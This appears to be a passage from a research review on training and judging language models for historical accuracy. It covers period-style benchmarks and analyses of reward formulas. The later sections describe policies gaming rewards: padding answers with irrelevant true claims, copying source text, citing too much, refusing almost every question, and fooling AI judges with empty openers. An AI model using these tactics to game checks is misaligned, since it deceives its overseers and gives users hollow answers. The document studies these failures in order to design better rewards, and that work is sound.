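The Alsace and Moon examples come from passages of 1905–1914 that Underwood and colleagues collected for their 2025 study of anachronism. Alsace then belonged to Germany, and nobody had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The other two examples come from their later benchmark, *Chronologic*. One of its questions is about the main advantage of ferrite rod antennas, from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information". A judge evaluating a modern account would mark the same reply as an unhelpful refusal.

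Whether an account of an event is right depends on who is supposed to be writing as well as when. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a waste tank exploded in the Urals and spread radiation over nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident. That description would be a serious distortion on a modern museum label, but it would be right in a text written as if by a Soviet official in 1957, where a frank paragraph about radiation would be wrong.

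A judge told only to check "historical accuracy" has to guess which of these standards to apply. Its instructions should name the task, the evidence it may use and, for text written as if in the past, the supposed date and writer.

### A graph of facts as the reward

For modern accounts, one option is to compare the facts in an answer with a list that experts have checked. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kongzi*, did this for a model that answers questions about Chinese history. Software extracts the people, places and dates from the model's answer, along with the relations between them, and arranges them in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states one relation. A second program converts this graph and a reference graph into lists of numbers, and the reward measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

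factual reward = cos(f(graph of the answer), f(reference graph))

Experts verified the entities and relations in the reference graphs for 3,000 factual passages. The full reward combines this score with scores for logical coherence, correct format and lack of repetition.

This kind of reward should catch errors such as accepting the false premise of one of the paper's test questions, which asks why Zhu Yuanzhang, the founder of the Ming dynasty, killed Zhang Liang. Zhang Liang advised the first Han emperor more than 1,500 years earlier, so a link with Zhu as his killer would match nothing in a sound reference graph.

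After reinforcement learning, the larger Kongzi model's accuracy on a Chinese history test rose from 87.6% to 90.4%, and the smaller one's from 59.4% to 71.2%. Three AI judges also rated both models' historical accuracy higher than before, though their scores differed. Gemini 2.5 gave the larger model 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave it 58 and Qwen-Max gave it 56. These results compare models trained with the whole reward to models without it, so they don't show how much the graph contributed.

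The graph also leaves out much of what historians write. Zhu did execute some of the men who had helped him to power, including the general Lan Yu. A graph can easily hold the link "Zhu executed Lan Yu", but it has no obvious place for an argument about why he did it. Yang and colleagues sorted their corpus into factual statements and texts that call for reasoning, such as those about causes or the meaning of events, and took the passages for the graphs from the factual part. A graph would also need extra structure to show that historians dispute a claim, as they do with Lovelace's program, or that only one hostile chronicler reports it.

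When a whole answer gets one similarity score, a true fact that is missing from the reference graph can lower the score just as a false one can, and the score doesn't show which link caused the drop. However, the method has an advantage over precision, because the score also falls when an answer leaves out something important.

### True statements that mislead

Omission is a common failure. Ortu and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short narratives for each, one factual and one following a documented distortion. They had five models write about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three AI judges compared each response with both narratives and decided by majority whether it was closer to the factual one.

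With neutral prompts, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral 7B) of responses failed this test. The judges then graded the failures. Outright endorsement of the distorted version made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of the grades, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1-mini, over half of the grades were for responses that mentioned the event but softened or removed its worst facts. One of the paper's examples of such wording is "population displacement during conflict" for a genocide. Social media posts and museum labels were among the worst formats, and textbook passages and fact checks were among the best.

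Precision doesn't measure omissions. If a model writes five true sentences about the Kyshtym disaster and none of them mentions radiation, it still scores 5/5. A reward for modern history therefore needs a list of facts that the account must include, like the lists that Cheng and colleagues' annotators wrote for questions about images.

The 1-to-4 grades for failures would make a poor reward by themselves. The three judges agreed fairly well on whether a response was closer to the factual narrative, with an AC1 of 0.656. But when they graded the failures, they chose the same grade only 59% of the time, and the corresponding coefficient for ordered grades was 0.351.

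Even the simpler verdict was less consistent across judges when the prompts asked for the distorted version. By majority vote, every model failed at least 80% of the time on these prompts. But the Gemma judge gave Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the highest failure rates of the five models, while the other two judges gave them the lowest. A developer who used only one judge could have reached opposite conclusions about which models best resist such requests, depending on the judge.

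### How much thirty responses can show

To validate the AI judges, Ortu and colleagues had five people label 30 responses independently. Agreement among the people, measured by AC1, was 0.560. The AC1 between the judges' majority verdict and the people's majority verdict was 0.724, and the two verdicts matched 86.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators.

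The two AC1 figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement between individuals and the other measures agreement between majorities. Suppose every person and AI judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Two people will then agree on 68% of responses. A majority of three judges will agree with a majority of five people on about 85%, because voting removes many individual mistakes. A gap like the one in the study could therefore appear even if each AI judge were only as good as each person. A fairer test would compare each person, and each AI judge, with the majority of the remaining people.

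The sample is also very small. No whole number of correct responses out of 30 gives an accuracy of 86.2%, but 25 out of 29 does, so one response may have been left out of the calculation. With 25 out of 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 95%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 185 responses.

On average, about 18% of the responses to neutral prompts failed the factual test. If the sample had the same mix, it contained only about five failures, far too few to estimate how often the judges miss a distortion, which is the error that matters most. The researchers also acknowledge that no professional historians helped build the dataset or evaluate the responses. If a factual narrative leaves out something important, raters without specialist knowledge may not notice.

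Thirty responses are enough to show that a judge does no better than chance, but too few to justify using a judge's verdicts as a reward for thousands of training examples.

### Modern readers and period prose

Period text is harder to check, because nobody alive today was reading or writing in 1913. In the 2025 study by Underwood and colleagues, the three experts who judged plausibility for 1914 reached only moderate agreement, even after calibration and discussion, and they often had to do research before deciding. Some questions couldn't be settled by looking up a fact, such as how ethnocentric a passage should be for its date. The experts found 80% of the best model's answers plausible, but they hadn't judged any genuine passages in the same way, so it was unclear how good 80% was.

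The researchers then tried a comparison. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, one from a period book and three from models, and tried to pick the genuine one:

| Source of the passage | How often experts chose it as genuine |
|---|---|
| Book of 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period passages | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

By guessing, the experts would have picked the real passage 25% of the time. They did much better, but still mistook the fine-tuned model's text for the real passage fairly often. This comparison gives a clearer result than the earlier verdicts because it shows how convincing the genuine prose was.

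The researchers had trained a classifier to estimate when a text was published. It gave almost exactly the same distribution of dates to real prose of the period as to text from a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages. A reward based on that classifier would have done little to improve this model further, even though readers could still tell a similar model's answers from authentic ones.

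Prompting GPT-4o was much less effective than fine-tuning. The prompt gave the publication date and a sample of period prose to continue, but the classifier still placed most of the output in the twenty-first century. Using 20 samples was no better than using one.

That finding is now out of date for the strongest models. On *Chronologic*, GPT-4o's prose sounded 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's was only 4 years off. Writing a passage that suits a particular writer is still difficult. The best models score about 72 out of 100, while genuine answers average 90. Underwood and colleagues report that models tend to exaggerate what seems old-fashioned by adding "thees" and "thous" where they don't belong or making female characters too pious.

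### How Chronologic scores an answer

The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts. Because nearly all the reference answers come from those texts, the standard doesn't depend on a modern reader's idea of the period. Separate tools score style and substance.

Two trained classifiers score style. One estimates when a passage was written, and the other estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. They are useful because the signs can be very slight. A medical textbook of 1888 calls the ventricular stroke "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model writes that contraction is "the primary driver". Every word in the modern version existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The modern phrase also allows for other causes, whereas "real cause" implies there is only one.

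The raw estimates are unreliable for single passages, since the date classifier's typical error is about 17 years. Underwood and colleagues therefore rank each answer against genuine passages of similar date and length, then check whether a model's answers as a group are distributed like genuine passages. This works for a benchmark, but a reward has to score one answer at a time, so it would be much noisier.

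The classifier that looks for human authorship has another weakness. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period books raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 but lowered its score for filling in missing text from 65.6 to 38.9. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity measure much weight.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges substance on the 520 simpler questions. It compares the model's answer with a genuine one without being told which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. When the researchers tested the judge on answers already known to be right or wrong, it accepted about 3% of the wrong ones and rejected about 4% of the right ones. These rates are low partly because the researchers moved any question on which the judge often accepted wrong answers to a more elaborate procedure.

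That procedure covers the other 346 questions. For each one, Claude Sonnet 5 first compares the reference passages with each other, in both orders. These passages include genuine answers and wrong ones from other books, language models or the question writers. A formula of the kind GopherCite's reward model used for preferences then converts the results into a strength for each passage. The judge compares the new answer with every reference to place it on the same scale. Each question also has a rubric that lists reasons for rejecting an answer.

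One question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 might have answered someone who thought rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. GPT-4o replied that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat passages from two other period books but lost to two imitations by newer models, and scored only 0.16. The judge gave no reasons, but its rubric calls for rejecting answers that show too much knowledge of the future.

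The judge ranked the best imitation for this question, by Claude Opus 5, almost level with one of the two genuine passages. Human editors had marked the imitation as partly valid, so the judge may have been right. But the judge comes from the same model family as Opus 5, and Underwood and colleagues say they would need to validate a different judge before testing Anthropic's models.

To validate the procedure, the researchers had six people compare 90 pairs of model answers, with two people judging each pair. The two people chose the same answer 66.7% of the time, and the automatic ranking agreed with a person 68.9% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so the agreement between people corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33. The researchers deliberately included many close pairs, which lowers both agreement rates. The result supports using the judge to rank models over hundreds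 of questions, as the researchers do, but gives much less support for using its single verdicts as training rewards.

### Why one persona can't stand for a period

The Macaulay question asks for the view of Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu held that Indians had led the way in introducing Western education, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. The British commission of 1882 credited Macaulay instead. Both views come from the century that the benchmark covers, so a judge whose prompt said only "You are a reader of the period" could not tell from date or style which answer is right.

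A persona such as "an educated reader of 1922" would leave the same gap, since it could fit both a British official and an Indian nationalist. If the model given this persona associates educated readers with British ones, it could reject Basu's own words as untypical of the time. A developer could write a narrower persona, but would need evidence of what that person thought. A passage from Basu's book provides that evidence directly, and others can check the verdict against it.

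Underwood and colleagues use some questions with more than one context, so a passage that counts as wrong for a Theosophical magazine's view of the soul after death can be the right answer for a different religious writer. To measure how much the context matters, they also gave GPT-5.4 the questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer and date. Its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. A judge that ignored the context could not notice that a passage was written for the wrong writer or date.

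Published texts also over-represent people who could get published. The benchmark includes books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works printed in Bombay and Tokyo, but a reward built on such sources still can't represent everyone who lived at the time.

### A modern judge for a model from 1930

Some researchers try to avoid anachronism by training a vintage model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one in *Introducing talkie* and say it is the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and legal cases.

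A model trained this way can continue a text but doesn't yet know how to hold a conversation. Ordinary training data for chatbots would have taught it modern facts and manners, so the researchers built their own in three stages:

1. They made questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and trained the model on them.
2. They generated requests, such as prompts to summarise a document, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's responses. Online preference training then favoured the responses that the judge preferred.
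3. They trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6, to remove remaining rough edges.

During the second stage, Sonnet's average rating of talkie's responses to test prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The rating measured only how well talkie followed instructions, not groundedness or period fit. Sonnet also supplied the training signal, so the increase shows that talkie learned to meet Sonnet's criteria.

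Levine and colleagues say that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, an earlier version with seven billion parameters spoke in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with a modern layout, the policy learns that layout, even if it learns no modern facts.

Other tests suggest that the training as a whole also helped somewhat. On *Chronologic*, the base model's prose sounded 30 years too modern on average, compared with about 13 years for the conversational version. The base model had never learned to follow requests such as "write as if in 1850", so much of the gain may come from the conversational version understanding the task. Because the test measures the apparent date of the prose, it could also miss changes in layout or in the model's manner towards the user.

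### Present-day assumptions in modern judges

The modern judge could also bring assumptions that are harder to see than a numbered list. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 702 mostly German descriptions of weather from 1500 to 2000. The models rated each month's temperature from −3 to +3. Climate historians had already assigned ratings on the same scale, relative to what was normal for the place and time.

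As the texts got later, every model's errors shifted towards "too warm", by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century. The shift was smallest for Sonnet and largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it adds up to about one point over three centuries. The researchers then removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and retested four of the models. The trend hardly changed, so they conclude that the models apply a present-day assumption about climate instead of adjusting to the text's date.

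The trend is clear, but that explanation is less certain. An assumption that ignored the date would shift the ratings in every century by a similar amount, so something in the texts must still differ between centuries, such as spelling, the kind of document or remaining date clues. Creanga and Dinu mention several of these. The trend also accounts for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, so most mistakes have other causes.

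Developers should check a judge's errors separately for each period. Gemini's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings about as well as a simple word-frequency model's did, but Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large. An overall correlation would not have shown the size of the errors or how they changed over time.

### Restricting answers to old words

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, limit what modern models can add during this later training of *TypewriterLM*, a model with a cutoff of 1913. They start each training answer from a passage written before that date. A program accepts the answer only if every word appears in the passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou", with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Numbers must also appear in the passage.

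Modern models still help produce the training examples. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, and an AI judge helped choose the answers. For a larger set of almost 288,000 examples, the 1913 model learned to write the questions itself, but an AI judge again filtered the results. The judge can't insert a modern word into an answer, but its preferences still affect which answers the model learns from.

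Despite the restriction, the better version nearly tied with GPT-1900, a model whose training used answers that modern models had written freely. It won 46.5% of comparisons on 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, though it is more than twice the size of GPT-1900. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which may be biased toward answers in a modern style.

A word check like this would be a useful part of a reward because it takes little compute and its standard doesn't change over time. But it can't replace a check for support, because "France attacked Germany" and "Germany attacked France" contain the same words, and a passage that supports one may contradict the other.

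### Vintage models as judges

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their vintage models as judges, so that the whole training process stays within the period. A judge trained without any web text would not have learned from it to prefer answers that resemble websites.

Current vintage models have too little historical knowledge to do this job alone. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about historical events from before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie did best, but it gave both the correct year and some correct information for only 34.5% of the events. It gave some correct information for 53.3%, whether or not the year was right. Without documents, a judge with no knowledge of an event can't tell a true account of it from an invented one.

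An AI judge also has to be able to follow its instructions. When Underwood and colleagues asked models to fill in missing text, talkie scored 6.3 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0. A model that does poorly on this task would probably also do poorly at applying a detailed rubric.

Vintage models are not completely free of later knowledge either. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *TypewriterLM* produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to journals and other serials that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards. The library catalogue dated every volume by the first one, so later volumes passed as pre-1913 text. Such leaks are rare in their tests, but a judge that has them could approve anachronisms it is supposed to catch.

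A vintage model could judge in another way that requires no instructions. It assigns a probability to any passage, and prose that suits its training period should get a higher one. Underwood and colleagues tested this by checking whether models gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Levine and colleagues had also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but web text as its training data, which makes the effect of the old texts easier to see:

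| How often the genuine answer was the most probable | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Training on old text clearly helped. But random guessing would score between 12% and 25% on questions with one right answer and three to seven wrong ones, so 24.9% is poor for passages that depend on the writer's point of view. Old training data don't solve the Macaulay problem, since a model trained on both Basu and the British commission still has to work out whose view the answer should reflect.

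Modern reasoning models did better at a related task. When Underwood and colleagues showed these models a genuine answer beside one of the models' own weak imitations, they chose the genuine one between 71% and 84% of the time. For now, the best approach is probably to have a modern judge compare a text's claims and viewpoint with passages from the period, and to use a vintage model's probabilities as an additional check on wording.

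The modern judge would still have to follow old evidence that conflicts with what it learned in training. A developer could easily test this with old reference books, for example by giving the judge a 1910 encyclopedia entry that blames beri-beri on a fungus and asking whether the entry supports that claim. A judge that answers no would penalize a policy for writing what people in 1910 believed.

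## Turning verdicts into a reward, and how models game it

To train a policy, developers have to convert an evaluator's verdicts into one number per answer. The formula determines which changes to an answer raise the reward. Removing a false claim should raise it, but under several published formulas, adding a trivial true claim raises it too.

### Precision and padding

The simplest reward is precision, S/T. A policy can raise it by correcting errors or by leaving out every uncertain claim. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 1, the same as an answer with fifty claims that are all correct.

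In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report that policies in their experiments took this shortcut and wrote much shorter answers. Also rewarding the number of correct facts opened another shortcut. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one policy called him an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it.

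They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. In the third, R is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

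The added 1 avoids division by zero, and it also makes very short answers less attractive. One supported claim out of one now earns 0.50, while fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. But it doesn't stop padding. Suppose a policy writes eight claims, six of them supported. It could then add ten true but irrelevant claims, or delete the two errors:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | S / (1 + T) | All-or-nothing reward |
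|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Ten irrelevant claims added | 16 of 18 | 0.89 | 16/19 = 0.84 | 0 |
| Two errors deleted | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 1 |

Under the first part of the formula, a padded answer gets almost as high a reward as a corrected one. Padding is also easier, because the policy can do it without identifying which of its claims are wrong. If these three answers formed a group in training, their mean reward would be 0.79. Both the padded and the corrected answer are above the mean, so the update would make both more likely.

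The detail term can make a padded answer score higher than a corrected one. With λ = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 1.13 for the padded answer and 1.05 for the corrected one. If μ is also 0.1 and the judge prefers only the corrected answer, that answer's score rises to 1.15, which puts it ahead by only 0.02.

### What the relevance term bought

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different parts of the reward switched on. They measured precision and supported claims with VeriScore on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o, which played no part in training, compared each model's answers with the untrained model's:

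| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

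The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that its answers made general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at precision and claim counts would have ranked this model best of the six.

The relevance term lowered precision slightly and brought the win rate back above 50%. The researchers' main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to zero. Its published gains are 23.1 points of precision and 23% more supported claims.

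The DPO model reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. This result is less informative than it looks because the model's training pairs came from a ranking by precision alone, with no relevance signal. Online training without the relevance term also won less than 50% of comparisons.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore's method for both the training reward and the final test, but during training they used a faster implementation with a different model. It checked an answer in under five seconds, with 32 GPUs running the verifier. Both versions give credit to filler. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked the results and that a policy may adapt to the quirks of one set of tools.

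*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and combines it with scores for general quality, format and length. The length term penalises long answers, which discourages padding, whereas a detail term encourages it. A checklist can also give credit only for the facts on it, so the policy gains less from adding others, such as facts about immigration law. But somebody has to decide in advance which facts belong on the list.

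### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* calls its pass-or-fail check for contradictions Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). In the example above, if the evidence contradicts the two errors, the original and padded answers both get zero reward, and training makes only the corrected answer more likely.

This makes padding risky. If each added claim has a 95% chance of passing, ten will all pass about 60% of the time. But once a policy has removed its errors, it can pad safely with claims that nobody would dispute, such as that garden designers consider the soil. A very short answer is safer still, and one without any claims can't contradict the evidence. The penalty for moving away from the starting model has to keep the policy from writing such answers.

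In the published results, the method cut hallucination rates in long answers by 39.3% and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. The researchers report no loss in mathematics, coding or following instructions, whereas rewards with partial credit reduced quality.

A weak policy can learn from partial credit. Deleting one of two errors raises precision but leaves an all-or-nothing reward at zero. In the tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the untrained Llama model wrote 22 unsupported claims per answer. If an evaluator failed every answer with an unsupported claim, nearly all of that model's answers would score zero, and a policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. Binary RAR avoids some of these zeros by failing only answers with contradicted claims, but then invented claims can pass if they are too obscure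 to be contradicted.

An all-or-nothing reward therefore suits a policy that is already mostly accurate, or short answers in which one error is fatal.

### The price of "I don't know"

The reward also affects whether a model does better by guessing or by refusing to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Under S/(1 + T), a plain refusal earns 0 because it contains no supported claims, while an answer with one supported claim out of four earns 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. This rewards a policy for answering even when it doesn't know the subject.

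TruthRL (2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A policy with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1 for answering, so it should answer only when p is above one half. TruthRL reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 21.1% higher truthfulness, a score that combines the three outcomes.

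Developers can move this threshold. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and a refusal earns c, answering pays when

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model has more than a 2/3 chance of being right. On SimpleQA, where small models are right only a few percent of the time, a small model maximises this reward by refusing nearly every question.

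Four of the five KnowRL runs by Amatya and colleagues ended that way, with the policy refusing at least 96% of the time by the final fifth of training. The fifth run began with a supervised stage, used a learning rate ten times lower than the one in the released code, and refused only 0.2% of the time. The formula alone therefore didn't determine the outcome, since a policy that almost never refuses has little chance to learn that refusing increases its reward.

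With these values, a refusal gets the same reward whether or not the evidence contains the answer. The two cases should get different rewards, and TruthRL's 0 is a reasonable default only when nobody knows which case applies.

### Five methods on one model

The published gains come from different models, prompts and measures. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods to compare them directly, and found no substantial gain over the untrained model:

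| Method | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | SimpleQA questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 41.6% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 42.4% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 43.5% | 81.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 23.1% | 41.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

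FAITH appears to have the best precision only because its biographies contain less than one claim on average. The three-part reward produced one other significant gain, of 0.017 in the combined score for precision and recall with irrelevant claims removed. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the recall target from 20 claims to 23.

Some answers from a policy trained on the precision term were clearly padded. Its answer to a request for a biography of the humorist Shaolin expressed uncertainty about who he was, then described the Shaolin Temple, and scored 0.84. An answer about Rangi Te Kanawa gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. An answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez contained nothing about him and scored 0.93. This run left out the relevance term, but including it couldn't have changed much because its weight is only 0.1.

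These examples show that filler increases the reward, but not that training increased the amount of filler. About 36% of the biographies from the three-part reward contained filler, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produced long answers. The falling win rate in the original researchers' experiments is better evidence that training can lead to filler.

The rewards don't fully explain the two large drops on TruthfulQA either. Several methods begin with supervised training on example answers, before any reward is used. After that stage alone, accuracy was already 23.6% for the three-part method and 16.5% for FAITH. FAITH's supervised examples are short answers to quiz questions, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, where it stayed after reinforcement learning.

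The comparison has other limits. For the three-part reward, Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. They trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, while the original researchers updated the whole model. The average reward rose from 0.704 to 0.718 while individual batches varied by up to 0.9, so the policy had barely started to learn. They also ran each method only once, on one model.

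This is good evidence that the published gains are hard to reproduce on a smaller budget, but poor evidence about what the three-part reward does at full scale. The researchers tested FLAME more fully by also retraining it at its original size of 70 billion parameters. It improved accuracy on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But its answers beat the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, so the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness didn't replicate.

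### Copying the evidence

When the policy can see the evidence, it can earn reward without any knowledge by copying sentences from a source. The source will almost certainly support them.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for faithfulness to them. During training, the reward rose to 98.9 out of 100, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share of answers containing the correct answer word for word fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The share of copied text nearly doubled before the halfway point.

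The researchers tried three alternatives. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but made answers shorter and emptier and increased refusals. A penalty on copying reduced copying, but the policy declined 64.5% of questions, and 67.4% of what it wrote was vacuous. DPO also led to copying, even when the two answers in each pair copied about equally.

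Part of the problem is that each answer gets a single score. If a high-scoring answer mixes three copied sentences with one that the policy composed, the update makes all four more likely. The paper proposes assigning credit to the sentences that the policy writes itself. Crediting sentences separately seems more promising than adding another penalty on the whole answer, since each earlier penalty led the policy to a new shortcut.

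If a developer replaces the judge with a measure of word overlap with the source, the policy can raise its reward simply by copying. A developer might still choose overlap to save money, since it takes little compute and, in ordinary answers, seems to indicate grounding.

Models can also game a reward by citing too much. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies explained decisions by listing the features that had led to them, and the researchers could calculate each explanation's true quality. One reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. By the end, the average reward was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough.

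A policy can also game the reward by adding references. Attaching ten to a sentence raises the chance that at least one supports that sentence, and a judge that checks only for sufficient support won't penalize the unnecessary ones. Developers can guard against this by also checking whether each reference contributes anything.

Another reward in the same study gave credit for the right decision regardless of the explanation. Almost from the start, every answer contained the right decision and scored 1, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A reward curve stuck at 100% can therefore mean that the test is too easy rather than that the policy has mastered the task.

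### Lenient and strict judges

The policy can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as gaps in the formula. Making the judge stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of mistake but increases another.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained two models on factual questions with four AI judges and varied how sure a judge had to be before it accepted an answer. At the default threshold, the models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because a judge had rewarded those answers, and they withheld almost nothing they knew. At a much stricter threshold, they learned only about one wrong answer per 100 training questions but withheld 20 to 44 known answers per 100 new questions.

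A strict judge therefore isn't always the safe choice. A developer who measures only errors would see a large improvement from the stricter threshold but miss the lost answers. Whether errors or lost answers matter more depends on the use. A medical assistant might reasonably decline to answer more often than a quiz game.

A panel of judges would probably not fix this, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it 61% to 88% of the time, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted it. A majority vote would keep most of these shared rejections, and the policy would learn to withhold the same knowledge.

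### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

AI judges can also accept answers with no substance. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single punctuation mark or an opening such as "Thought process:" could lead many judges to mark a problem as solved. A list of such flaws is of limited use to a training team, though, because a policy may never exploit most of them.

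Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict the first loophole that a policy will exploit. They measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 empty patterns and how often the judge accepted each one. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's exposure:

exposure = rate at which the policy produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

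Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes the judge half the time is rewarded about five times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once. Training therefore reinforces the first pattern far more often, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it came from, with 93.3%, was exploited in one.

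Every case occurred on hard problems, where an empty answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Under the standard formula, a lone accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, but if six of the eight pass, each gets only +0.58. The empty answer therefore has a much larger effect on the policy than it would on an easier problem.

To get these results, the researchers had to train the policy on examples that contained the patterns, because only 19 of almost 175,000 answers from the unaltered policy fitted any of them. In most runs, about a quarter of the training examples contained the patterns, although a smaller test with 3% to 3.8% gave the same result all six times. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics problems with known answers.

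Exposure could be even more useful for groundedness, because developers wouldn't need to plant the relevant patterns. An untrained model already copies from its sources, and filler is common in long biographies. Before training, a developer could sample a few thousand answers, count those that copy, pad, refuse or cite too much, and check how often the judge rewards each kind. Using exposure this way extrapolates from empty mathematics answers to much subtler habits, but the measurement takes little work, and the developer would learn something about the judge even if the prediction failed.

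Blocking one pattern may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Later in training, the policy can also switch from the first pattern it exploited to one that the judge accepts more readily. Exposure measured at the start doesn't predict these switches.

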